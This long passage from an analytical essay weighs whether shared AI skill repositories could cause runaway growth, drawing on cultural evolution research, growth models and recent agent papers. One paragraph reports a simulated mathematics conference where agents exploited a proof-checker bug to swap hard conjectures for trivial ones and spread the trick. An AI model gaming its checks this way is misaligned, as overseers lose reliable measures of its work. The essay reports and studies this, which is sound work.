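The second premise is only partly true. In the best-known evidence on primate groups, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that species with larger groups have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. So that leap came with better brains. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a simulation in which social learning and large brains evolved together, provided that the animals copied one another very accurately. Brains and culture probably drove each other's evolution for millions of years. The premise fits the last ten thousand years much better, because culture changed enormously while brains hardly changed.

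Even if every past leap had been social, the next one might not be. Human societies had to improve their organisation because they had no quick way to improve their brains. As Genewein and colleagues point out, developers can rapidly change an AI's code and design, which are the equivalent of its genes. The historical pattern may therefore reflect a limit that AI doesn't have. To reach their conclusion, Evans and colleagues would also have to show that organising agents will bring more progress than improving the base model inside them.

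The finding about debates doesn't show this either, because the debates took place inside one model. It is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning. But a million agents with the same weights might disagree too little for their numbers to matter.

A weaker conclusion still holds. Organising agents better is compatible with building better base models, and a well-organised society of agents might build those models. Human history offers more evidence about how much organisation can add.

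### The collective brain

Cumulative culture is knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what any individual could work out alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared it to a ratchet, a wheel that turns forward but can't slip back. *The origins of human cumulative culture* gives the example of a BaYaka community in Congo whose members together knew 32 medicinal plants, although no single person knew them all. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that gorillas use nine of these plants and chimpanzees use six.

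Some researchers call a society that works this way a collective brain. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that an invention doesn't depend on a particular inventor, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. Most people only partly understand the tools they use, but they can still improve them by copying whatever works. Large leaps usually come from luck or from combining existing ideas.

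Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that the rate of innovation depends heavily on how many people learn from one another, how accurately they copy, and how much their ideas and practices vary. A skill repository does extremely well on the first two, since any number of agents can read exact copies of its files. But there may be little variation among the agents, because many of them are copies of a few base models.

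### Why small groups might lose skills

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich examined how the size of a group affects its knowledge. He started from the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years.

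In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most learners fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill, z, changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of people who learn from one another and ln is the natural logarithm. α (alpha) is how far copies typically fall short, so it is larger for difficult skills, and β (beta) is how much they vary. (These symbols have nothing to do with the α and β in earlier formulas.)

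Suppose α is 5 and β is 1. A group of about 83 people then maintains its skill level. A group of 40 loses 0.7 points per generation, and a group of 1,000 gains 2.5. A harder skill with an α of 8 takes about 1,700 people to maintain, so the group of 1,000 would improve at the easy skill while gradually losing the hard one. Henrich thought something like this had happened in Tasmania.

The model gives little support to the idea that sharing causes runaway growth. A million people gain 9.4 points per generation, less than four times as much as a thousand people do. A group that stays the same size improves at a constant rate. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* found the same logarithmic pattern in a different model of fully connected groups. A repository's perfect copies would greatly reduce the losses that Henrich describes, but preventing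 losses would not by itself make progress accelerate.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the model. They argue that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best expert available. They also say that the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making are bone points, which were easy to produce, while they went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. They found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other explanation for complex culture. Only two found an effect of population size, and most of the others supported environmental risk as an explanation.

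Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best expert only a tenth of the time, every gain or loss is a tenth as large, but gains don't turn into losses. This is a good answer, since the effect disappears only if nobody ever copies an expert. They also argued that the studies should have counted how many people exchange knowledge, because a small community in close contact with its neighbours belongs to a group much larger than its own population. That is reasonable too, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers have to measure the contact.

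They said less about Tasmania, leaving the evidence for a separate paper, and said that little in the theory depended on this one case. Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, still object that the model works only if people have implausibly high levels of skill. Population size probably matters under some conditions, but the archaeological evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause of complex technology.

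### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments can control who learns from whom. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (Derex, Beugin and colleagues, 2013), students played a computer game in which they made simple virtual arrowheads and complicated virtual fishing nets. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that 366 male students took part. They played 15 rounds in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned at the start, made improvements more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

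Andersson and Read (2014) dispute this result in *Group size and cultural complexity*. They reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. Fifteen rounds of a game are also weak evidence of what happens over centuries.

A later experiment is more relevant to a worldwide repository because it varied the connections within groups of the same size. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked players to find a cure for a virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. The players were 144 students in groups of six, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* Certain mixtures unlocked better ingredients along one of two paths. Each path had three steps, after which players could advance only by combining discoveries from both.

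In half the groups, everyone saw all the other members' mixtures after every trial. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs. Players in these groups saw only their partner's mixtures, but occasionally someone visited another pair.

| Discovery | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Third step of path A | 50% | 92% |
| Third step of path B | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

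Seven of the 12 partly connected groups reached the end of both paths, and none of the 12 fully connected groups did. If the connections made no difference, a gap this large in the same direction would occur by chance about once in 440 times. The fully connected groups did better at first, but their members quickly copied whoever was ahead, so each group went down one path. On average, these groups found their best mixture after only 35 of the 72 trials. The separate pairs in the partly connected groups often took different paths and could combine their discoveries when they met.

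The fully connected players got stuck without needing to forget anything. They could have gone back to the other path at any time, but its early steps were worth less than what they already had. A repository that keeps every lesson could fail the same way if its agents always choose the skill with the best record, as OpenKAGE's ranking encourages. EvoLib's partly random choice of lessons offers some protection. Using several repositories that exchange skills only occasionally might also help.

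Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) found in *Divide and conquer* that too much separation also does harm, and that an intermediate amount works best. One reason is that small, isolated groups of people forget things. A store of files need not, so the best arrangement for agents may be more divided than the best one for people. The advantage of separation also depends on the problem. Derex and Boyd mention an earlier experiment in which better-connected groups did better, but its players could jump from any solution straight to any other, which isn't possible when inventions build on earlier ones.

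### More people, more ideas

None of these experiments included the feedback that might cause acceleration, in which more knowledge leads to more people producing knowledge. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this feedback in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something and that anyone can use an invention once it exists. A population twice as large then improves its technology at twice the percentage rate. He also assumed that, for most of history, better technology made populations larger rather than richer, because they grew until food was scarce again.

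Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size. In the growth equation, r is 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Ord's version of Solomonoff's model. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, infinitely many doublings take 2,000 years in total. The 1960 forecast of an infinite population by 2026, which Thorstad uses as a warning, has nearly the same form.

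Kremer found that world population had followed this pattern roughly from prehistory until the mid-twentieth century. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The people of tiny Flinders Island, between Australia and Tasmania, had died out. The order matches the size of the regions, but there are only five, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

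Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) describe a similar loop between population and technology in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*. They think it fits the period since the last ice age reasonably well but find the slow progress of the long period before that very puzzling.

The acceleration stopped because a larger stock of ideas no longer led to faster population growth, not because ideas ran out. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. As people became richer, they had fewer children, so new technology raised incomes instead of producing more inventors. Kremer included this change in his model.

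Human culture is the best historical precedent for a collective explosion, because for thousands of years more people produced more shared knowledge, which supported more people, and growth sped up. This loop stopped long before it reached a physical limit, when people began to want fewer children. AI could restart it, since the number of AI agents depends on computing power rather than on how many children people want. However, Kremer's simplest model of the loop assumes that inventing never gets harder, which later measurements of research productivity contradict.

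### Too many combinations to try

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman proposed another reason why shared knowledge might grow explosively. New ideas may come from combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

Suppose people start with 20 ideas, try every new pair in each round, and find that one pair in ten gives them a useful new idea. The first 190 pairs yield 19 ideas, for a total of 39. Over the next four rounds the total rises to 94, 457, about 10,400 and more than five million, which is much faster than exponential growth.

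The fifth round would require more than 54 million trials, and trying out an idea takes time and money. If people can run only 1,000 trials per round, they get at most 100 new ideas each round, and growth becomes linear. If they can run ten trials for every idea they have, the stock of ideas doubles each round, which is ordinary exponential growth. Weitzman's full model also ends in exponential growth. The long-run growth rate depends on how much a society spends on turning possible ideas into working ones, because the society always has more possibilities than it can develop.

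The model fits skill repositories well, because a large repository has billions of possible pairs of skills, most of them surely useless. Agents could try these pairs much faster than people could, but mainly where a program can quickly check the result.

### Civilisation as a self-improving system

François Chollet, the AI researcher who doubts that any single mind can design its successor, agrees with Evans and colleagues that human intelligence is mostly collective, but draws almost the opposite conclusion. In his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that civilisation has been improving itself for thousands of years without any such explosion.

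He wrote that no individual could build a superhuman AI, but that civilisation might eventually do so, with the help of billions of people and everything they have stored in books, computers and institutions. In his view, the resulting AI could not build its successor alone either. It would become one more tool in a long-running loop that has brought only "measurably linear progress". As evidence, he said that physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000.

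In an interview on the AI Podcast, François Chollet explained why self-improving systems usually don't explode. When one part gets better, another becomes the bottleneck. Scientists who know more, for instance, also need longer training and work in narrower fields.

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) argues that Chollet's claim of linear progress is hard to reconcile with any chart of world economic output, which has grown exponentially. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* makes much the same argument. However, Chollet was measuring discoveries, not output, and Yudkowsky largely accepted that recent science had advanced at a steady pace, which he blamed on bureaucracy. As with chess ratings, the shape of the curve depends on the measure, so it doesn't settle the argument.

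Yudkowsky argued more persuasively that people are a poor guide to how well minds can combine. Like Solomonoff, he noted that people exchange ideas slowly, and he added that every child has to start learning from nothing. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an online game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves on a forum with the help of four strong players. It was only one game, but it shows that adding minds may achieve little if they combine badly. AI systems can copy what they know directly, which removes one of these obstacles.

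Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. In three days, it surpassed what people had learned over many centuries. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that no single system can outdo a civilisation's accumulated knowledge. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could play millions of games and learn from every result. Few areas of research offer such quick and reliable feedback.

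The two are closer on bottlenecks than they seem. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guessed that progress might then be only 50 times as fast, which would still be an extraordinary acceleration despite the severe bottleneck.

Chollet's evidence is also dated. He thought mathematics was advancing no faster than in 1920, but Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI results includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check. Most importantly, Chollet and Evans and colleagues all draw on a period in which human brains barely changed, so neither argument can show what would happen if the minds inside the loop improved as quickly as the knowledge they share. Chollet's examples prove that a feedback loop doesn't have to lead to explosive growth, but they don't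 rule it out in this case.

### Agent collectives as a route to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues do not take a side between these views. They count collectives as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, which they define as a system more capable than large human organisations. The other three are larger models, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves AI. On the collective route, developers would run millions of human-level agents, and no single agent would have to be much cleverer than a person. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of agents might grow about 25-fold a year.

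These agents could form something like a fully automated company, in which each specialises and together they solve problems that none could solve alone. They could also trade with one another in a market that nobody designed as a whole. Or central control could be much tighter than people can manage, because an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, while a human one can't and so needs layers of managers.

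Genewein and colleagues also describe how a collective might keep improving and compare this with human evolution. Changes to an AI's code and design correspond to genetic evolution. Storing anything that saves later effort, such as a proof, a program or a note, corresponds to cultural evolution, and a skill repository is one example. The third process is cooperation, which lets members specialise. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, even with every physics book at hand. Specialisation saves effort, which a group can spend on growing and specialising further.

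Simply enlarging a collective eventually stops helping, because the added effort of coordination cancels the gains. Gains build on one another only if the group uses what it saves to make further improvements. So far, most gains in AI collectives have come from agents working in parallel. Their specialisation is often superficial, since they are general-purpose models with different instructions.

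Several things could slow or stop this route. Human groups benefit from having members with different abilities, and nobody knows how far copies of one model can do the same. False or deceptive lessons might spread through the group, as Soltoggio and colleagues also feared. People working with agents may not be able to keep up. Agents trained on human ideas may also be poor at forming new concepts. A large collective might still achieve a great deal with existing concepts, but it would have to test any new ones against the physical world, which takes time.

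They also worry about evaluation. A group that improves itself needs a way to tell whether it is improving, and automatic tests have flaws that a large group of agents is good at finding. In one case they describe, agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a difficult conjecture with a trivial one. Other agents quickly adopted the trick for problems they couldn't solve. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the experiment thought these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a human.

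## Whether a shared repository could set off runaway growth

A company staffed by millions of agents would need somewhere to keep what they learn, and a skill repository is the obvious place. Whether that repository could set off runaway growth depends on what happens to its contents. There are four main possibilities:

1. Agents use the skills, while their base models stay the same.
2. The base models stay the same, but some of the skills teach agents how to make better skills.
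3. Developers train the next base models on the skills.
4. Agents use the skills to carry out AI research.

The four tests of a singularity (surpassing humans, self-reinforcing improvement, loss of predictability and singular growth) give different answers for these cases.

### A fixed model and a growing store

SkillClaw, the overnight system built by Ma and colleagues, is a small example of the first case. A simple equation shows how such a store might grow. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers:

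new useful skills per week = N × a × (1 − S/K)

N is the number of agents, a is the number of useful skills each one finds in a week, and S is the number of skills already in the store. K is the ceiling, the total number of useful skills this base model can discover and carry out. As the store fills, a growing share of what the agents find is already there.

Suppose each agent would add one skill a week to an empty store (a = 1), and the store can hold at most 100,000 skills (K = 100,000). A thousand agents add nearly 1,000 skills in the first week, 500 a week once the store is half full, and 100 a week once it is 90% full. They take about 230 weeks to reach 90%, while ten thousand agents take 23. Adding agents fills the store faster but doesn't raise the limit of 100,000 skills.

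*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) proves something similar about agents that keep revising their own code. If quality has a maximum and the first draft is 60% of the way there, later gains can't add up to more than the remaining 40%, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. Running several agents and keeping the best answer reaches the best agent's ceiling sooner but doesn't raise it. The proof is easy, but it's hard to know whether a frozen model has a fixed ceiling, which the paper openly states as an assumption.

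A majority vote could beat the best single agent, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 agents, all using Claude models, on 55 real software problems. A majority of the agents failed on 23 of the problems, and there was at least one that none of them solved. This supports the worry that agents built on similar models have the same weaknesses.

The evidence that real work levels off is weaker. In 401 programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed usually fell from one saved version to the next. But 9,395 sessions by programmers before AI tools existed show the same pattern, so the decline may reflect how both people and machines edit.

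### Is a skill store just a scaffold?

A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model, including its prompts, tools and tests. Ord imagines an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold while its model stays fixed. He writes that the agent might make some improvements, but that "it seems very unlikely to take off towards infinity".

A skill store looks like part of a scaffold. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which describes a frozen model rewriting its own harness, counts memory as part of the harness, along with prompts, tools and checks. It also reports that this rewriting helps under some conditions, but that further redesign brings little under others. The model also matters a great deal. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This approach beat more rigid methods with a strong model but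 lost to them with a medium one.

Ord's agent, though, works on its own design, while a repository collects lessons from jobs all over the world. An agent could not learn by redesigning itself that a certain payment service reports success when a payment has failed. A repository can therefore keep improving for much longer than a scaffold that learns only from itself. This is a reason to expect a higher plateau, but it doesn't make each gain larger than the last.

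A skill can also extend what a frozen model can do. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a script to run one test in isolation. The agent can then check repairs it could not check before.

A model often makes mistakes when following a long written procedure, while a computer's processor carries out billions of instructions without one. This is one reason to doubt the argument that new skills could add to a frozen model's abilities without limit, as new software does for a processor that never changes. Skills that contain code avoid some of these mistakes because the computer runs the code, but the model still has to write the code, find it and judge whether it suits the task.

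Nobody has measured how high the ceiling is, so the objection has some merit. If the agents used their skills to write a program that trained a better model, they would certainly get past the old ceiling, but they would no longer be working with a fixed model.

As long as the model stays fixed, a growing store of skills fails the tests of self-reinforcing improvement and singular growth. It probably also fails the test of unpredictability, since growth that levels off is fairly easy to forecast. It is most likely to pass the test of surpassing humans if groups of agents are compared with groups of people. If a base model already matched a skilled person at most kinds of work, millions of agents with access to every known procedure might outdo any human organisation, though mostly because of the base model's abilities.

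### Do n agents learn n² times faster?

Some people who build shared stores expect far more from them. Scott Taylor, whose company Memco makes shared memory for agents, writes that when n agents share discoveries, "the potential learning rate increases by n²". By this formula, ten agents could learn 100 times as fast as one.

Taylor doesn't derive the formula, but it might come from counting copies of skills as new discoveries. If ten agents each find one skill a week and share it, each agent gains ten skills, for a total of 100. The group has discovered only ten skills, and the other 90 are copies.

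At least at first, the total benefit of sharing grows with the square of the number of agents. If every agent has a use for every skill, doubling the number of agents doubles both the number of discoveries and the number of agents that benefit from each one. This is a good reason to build a repository, but the total benefit doesn't measure how fast the group learns.

*Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) calculates how much sharing speeds up learning in a standard problem. In this problem, k players face a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts and want to find the best one. If they share every result immediately, they can copy what a single ideal player would do and finish k times as fast as that player. If they can communicate only once, the speed-up is roughly the square root of k, which the paper proves is in general the best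 possible.

With 100 players, full sharing gives a speed-up of 100, and a single exchange gives about 10. The n² formula would give 10,000. Agents that use a repository exchange results all the time, so their speed-up should be closer to 100 than to 10 if they don't repeat one another's work.

Taylor's own figures are also modest. He reports that agents using Memco's product solve problems 50% faster and process 70% less text. These gains would be valuable, but the formula predicts a fourfold speed-up for just two agents.

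Even if the formula were right, it wouldn't produce runaway growth. With N² in place of N in the illustrative model, a thousand agents would fill 90% of the store in about 39 hours instead of 230 weeks, but the store would still be limited to 100,000 skills.

*Skill Evolving*, an essay promoting a similar product, uses the phrase "skill singularity" and argues that shared knowledge compounds. Its author spent three hours guiding an agent towards a good 33-second video, but the agent lost everything it had learned when the session closed. A shared store could save the next user those three hours, but the saving compounds only if that user spends them making more skills.

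### Skills for making skills

*SoK* defines meta-skills as skills for creating, changing or combining other skills. They seem more likely than ordinary skills to set off runaway growth because they can improve the process of improvement.

In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind, in which one agent improves the skills that other agents use. It studies where they failed, writes one or two new versions of the skill, tests them and sends each to a separate reviewer. The instructions for this procedure are themselves a skill, so the agent can revise them the same way. It judges a new set of instructions by how much better the resulting skills are. Tao and colleagues kept the scoring outside the agent's control so that it couldn't raise its score by changing the tests.

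*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a fast loop to revise skills and a slower loop to revise the instructions for revising them. Neither team retrained its base model. The table shows the percentage of tasks their agents completed.

| Test | No skill | Skill improved by the original procedure | Skill improved by a procedure that had improved itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, varied office and technical tasks (Tao and colleagues) | 45.5 | 55.9 | 60.7 |
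| OfficeQA, questions about documents (Wang and colleagues) | 31.8 | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| SealQA, questions that require searching (Wang and colleagues) | 29.2 | 37.2 | 45.3 |
| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.2 |

Improving the procedure helped on all four tests, but some of the gains are uncertain. The household scores are consistent with a test of only 52 tasks, which would make the 1.9-point gain a single extra success. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the simpler system also tried only one revision at a time and couldn't reuse ideas from its other attempts, so part of the gain on the question tests may come from a wider search. On SkillsBench, scores rose in four fields but fell in three, and the largest rise, 24 points in mathematics, is based on five tasks.

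Tao and colleagues attribute the improvement to a stricter rule about evidence. The agent had learned to accept a repair only when a test run showed progress on the original fault. This rule is good advice for almost any skill, but there may be few others as useful.

Runaway growth would require each round of improvement to make the next one larger or quicker. Wang and colleagues found some evidence against this. Their main run on OfficeQA had five rounds of skill revision and two revisions of the procedure, and scored 55.3%. In a separate experiment, the agent revised the procedure three times while the number of skill revisions varied. The score was 48.9% with six rounds, 41.4% with 12 and 39.8% with 24. They think the procedure went out of date when the agent revised it too seldom. A better schedule might prevent the decline, but these results show no sign of acceleration.

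*SoK* also warns that if a meta-skill produces a faulty skill, and agents then use that skill to make others, the errors build up along with the improvements.

In the illustrative model, meta-skills mainly increase a, the number of skills each agent finds in a week. Doubling a would let a thousand agents fill 90% of the store in 115 weeks instead of 230. Meta-skills may also raise the ceiling somewhat, since agents write better skills, but Tao and colleagues accept that with a fixed model the gains are "bounded by the expressiveness of skill packages". Unlike the first case, this one has a feedback loop, but it still fails the test of self-reinforcing improvement.

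### Training the next model on the store

The best reply to Ord's remark is that developers don't have to keep the model fixed. They can train its successor on the skills, and researchers have already found several ways to do this on a small scale.

*SKILL0* (2026) trains a model with written skills in its context and gradually removes them until the model can manage without any. In *SIRI* (2026), the same model acts as teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the skills. The student learns to copy the teacher's actions from runs in which a skill improved the result, and the developers can then discard the skills. *SkillCore* (2026) trains reusable procedures into the weights and keeps skills for particular tasks outside. Robots can pool experience in a similar way. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots contribute to one shared control program, which the system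 updates while they work.

If training a model on the repository only teaches it to do from memory what it could already do with the file open, the training doesn't at first extend what the model can do. But the model no longer has to search a large store, and it has more room in its context. It may then find skills that the old model couldn't. AlphaGo Zero learned Go through a similar cycle. Searching ahead produced better moves than the network's first guess, training taught the network to choose those moves without searching, and the next search started from a stronger network.

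Most office work, however, doesn't produce a clear winner as Go does, so a developer would risk training mistakes into the model along with the good procedures. Adding skills one after another also causes problems. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) examines what goes wrong when a model has learned many skills in sequence and isn't told which one a task needs.

Suppose training does raise the ceiling, so that K in the illustrative model grows with the number of skills in the store. If each skill adds half a skill to the ceiling, the store levels off at 200,000 skills instead of 100,000. If each adds 0.9, it levels off at a million. If each adds two, the store never fills up, but its growth becomes linear, with a thousand agents adding about 500 new skills a week, because each agent finds at most one a week.

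Even with a rising ceiling, therefore, the store grows exponentially only if each doubling of its size also doubles the number of new skills the agents find in a week. For faster growth, that number must more than double. This could happen if the new models were much better at finding skills, or if the skills saved or earned enough money to run many more agents.

Training also happens in steps. If the developers of 10,000 agents released a new model, with twice the ceiling, whenever the store was 90% full, the first model's store would take 23 weeks to reach that point, the second 34, the third 68 and the fourth 136. The rounds would stop getting longer only if the number of agents or their productivity doubled with every model. Even then growth would not be singular, because Ord's condition requires the rounds to shrink towards zero, and each round includes a training run. Daily updates,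 which *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* describes, would make the rounds much shorter, but no round could be shorter than a day.

Growth may also slow as there is less left to learn. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents do jobs and bring what they learn back to a central "hive mind" model. Patel expects the first thousand agents working as consultants to learn a great deal and the next thousand to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed.

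Yet Patel also predicted a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" from pooled experience, and *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes him as saying it could happen "even if there's no more algorithmic progress". The two views are compatible if he means one very large rise that later flattens. That could transform the economy without being runaway growth.

*8 Predictions* describes a loop that might speed up. The best model attracts the most work, learns the most from it and so becomes better still. This might give one company a growing lead, but the loop can't continue forever because the amount of work is limited. In a 2025 essay, Patel doubts that a company would even gain such a lead, because rival laboratories have always copied one another's advances quickly.

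Training on the store could nevertheless help AI surpass humans, and might count as self-reinforcing improvement if each model were better than the last at finding skills. It could also make AI harder to predict. *8 Predictions* points out that safety tests before release mean little if the model changes every day, and recommends monthly or quarterly inspections instead. The essay also predicts that AI systems will become more varied as they learn from different jobs, which would make them less likely to share blind spots.

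### Using the store to automate AI research

Ord gives six examples of feedback loops in which AI improves AI. Only one involves an AI rewriting the program around itself. In the other five, AI helps with making chips, designing chips, speeding up the main training run, improving the resulting model, or adjusting its own weights. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* groups improvements in algorithms, training data and other software into a "software feedback loop", which would need no new chips. Agents with the right skills could contribute to any of these loops.

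In a small example from their experiment, Tao and colleagues had their system write a skill for speeding up the code that runs neural networks on graphics chips. With this skill, agents made three test networks run 1.62 times as fast on average as the standard version, compared with 1.02 times without any skill. Two of the networks ran almost twice as fast, while the third hardly changed. Faster code reduces the computing time experiments need, which helps researchers build better models, but the gain is one-off for each piece of code.

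Whether such gains add up to runaway growth depends on λ and β, which measure duplicated effort and how quickly ideas get harder to find. A skill store could make growth run away if λ were already only slightly below β. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.65, so that each doubling of software efficiency takes about 3.5% longer than the one before. If sharing skills reduces duplicated work and raises λ to 0.7, each doubling takes about 3.4% less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. If the store instead made every AI researcher 50% more productive, research would run 50% faster, but λ and β would not change.

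So a repository might, in principle, turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. But with numbers like these, nobody would notice the difference for years, and if λ were much larger or smaller than β, the repository wouldn't determine whether progress sped up or slowed down.

A repository that set off runaway growth would probably be private, because leading AI companies guard their research methods. A laboratory that kept those methods in an internal repository could speed up its own research without sharing anything with outsiders. Millions of public skills for repairing spreadsheets and filling in forms would contribute much less, except through the money and computing power they saved.

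This is the only one of the four cases that already shows some sign of acceleration, since METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Nobody has shown how much of this, if any, comes from stored skills. Ord said in a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, before METR's assessment, that AI improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and Wiblin stressed the word "probably" in his summary.

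| Case | Surpassing humans | Self-reinforcing improvement | Loss of predictability | Singular growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, growing store | Only if the model is nearly there already | No | Unlikely | No |
| Fixed model, skills for making skills | Only if the model is nearly there already | There is a loop, but no sign that its gains grow | Unlikely | No |
| Store trains the next models | Possible | Possible, if each model finds more skills than the last | Possible | Very unlikely, because training takes time |
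| Store helps automate AI research | Possible | Yes, if AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder | Possible | Very unlikely, because training and experiments take time |

### Wikipedia and public code

Wikipedia and GitHub, the largest public collection of computer code, are shared, never stop growing, and hold more than any one person could know, but hardly anyone calls them singularities. These traits are therefore a weak reason to call a skill repository one.

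Designers of skill repositories borrow from both Wikipedia and code repositories. *SkillWiki* (2026) describes a system for producing and managing skills on a large scale, and its name and design recall Wikipedia. *Priced Guidance* (2026), a paper about whether language models can come up with research ideas, includes a proposal for a shared skill hub modelled on a package registry, which is a public catalogue of software that programs can install. Liang and colleagues list skill collections that people already distribute through GitHub and package managers. Since some skill repositories are code repositories, a definition that counts only one of the two kinds has to justify excluding the other.

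The obvious reason a shared skill repository might set off runaway growth when Wikipedia did not is that agents can use an entry at once. A person who reads Wikipedia's article on the saxophone still can't play the instrument, whereas an agent that opens the skill for broken date imports can repair the file within minutes. This difference is real, even though agents sometimes overlook a skill or follow it badly.

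Public code has long been a store of procedures that work immediately and help programmers extend the store. A program that installs a package can use it without having to learn anything, and a single update can reach millions of computers within days. Programmers have used shared code to write better shared code for decades, and many compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a computer can run, compile their own next versions. But people supplied the main improvements, and the result was steady progress.

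Using new skills immediately also speeds up only the fastest part of the loop. Copying a skill to a million agents might take minutes, while training a better base model takes months, so eliminating the copying time would hardly shorten the loop.

Requiring the store to help build better AI would make the definition stricter, but it would still count Wikipedia and public code as singularities. Developers have trained generations of language models on both, and AI researchers run their experiments on open-source software.

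A definition of the singularity that excludes existing skill repositories would have to specify who makes the improvements. Agents would have to write skills and use them to build better agents, which would then write better skills, with people no longer supplying the main advances. No skill repository does this today. If one ever became part of such a loop, the singularity would be the whole loop, including the research, computers and training runs, and the repository might not be essential to it.
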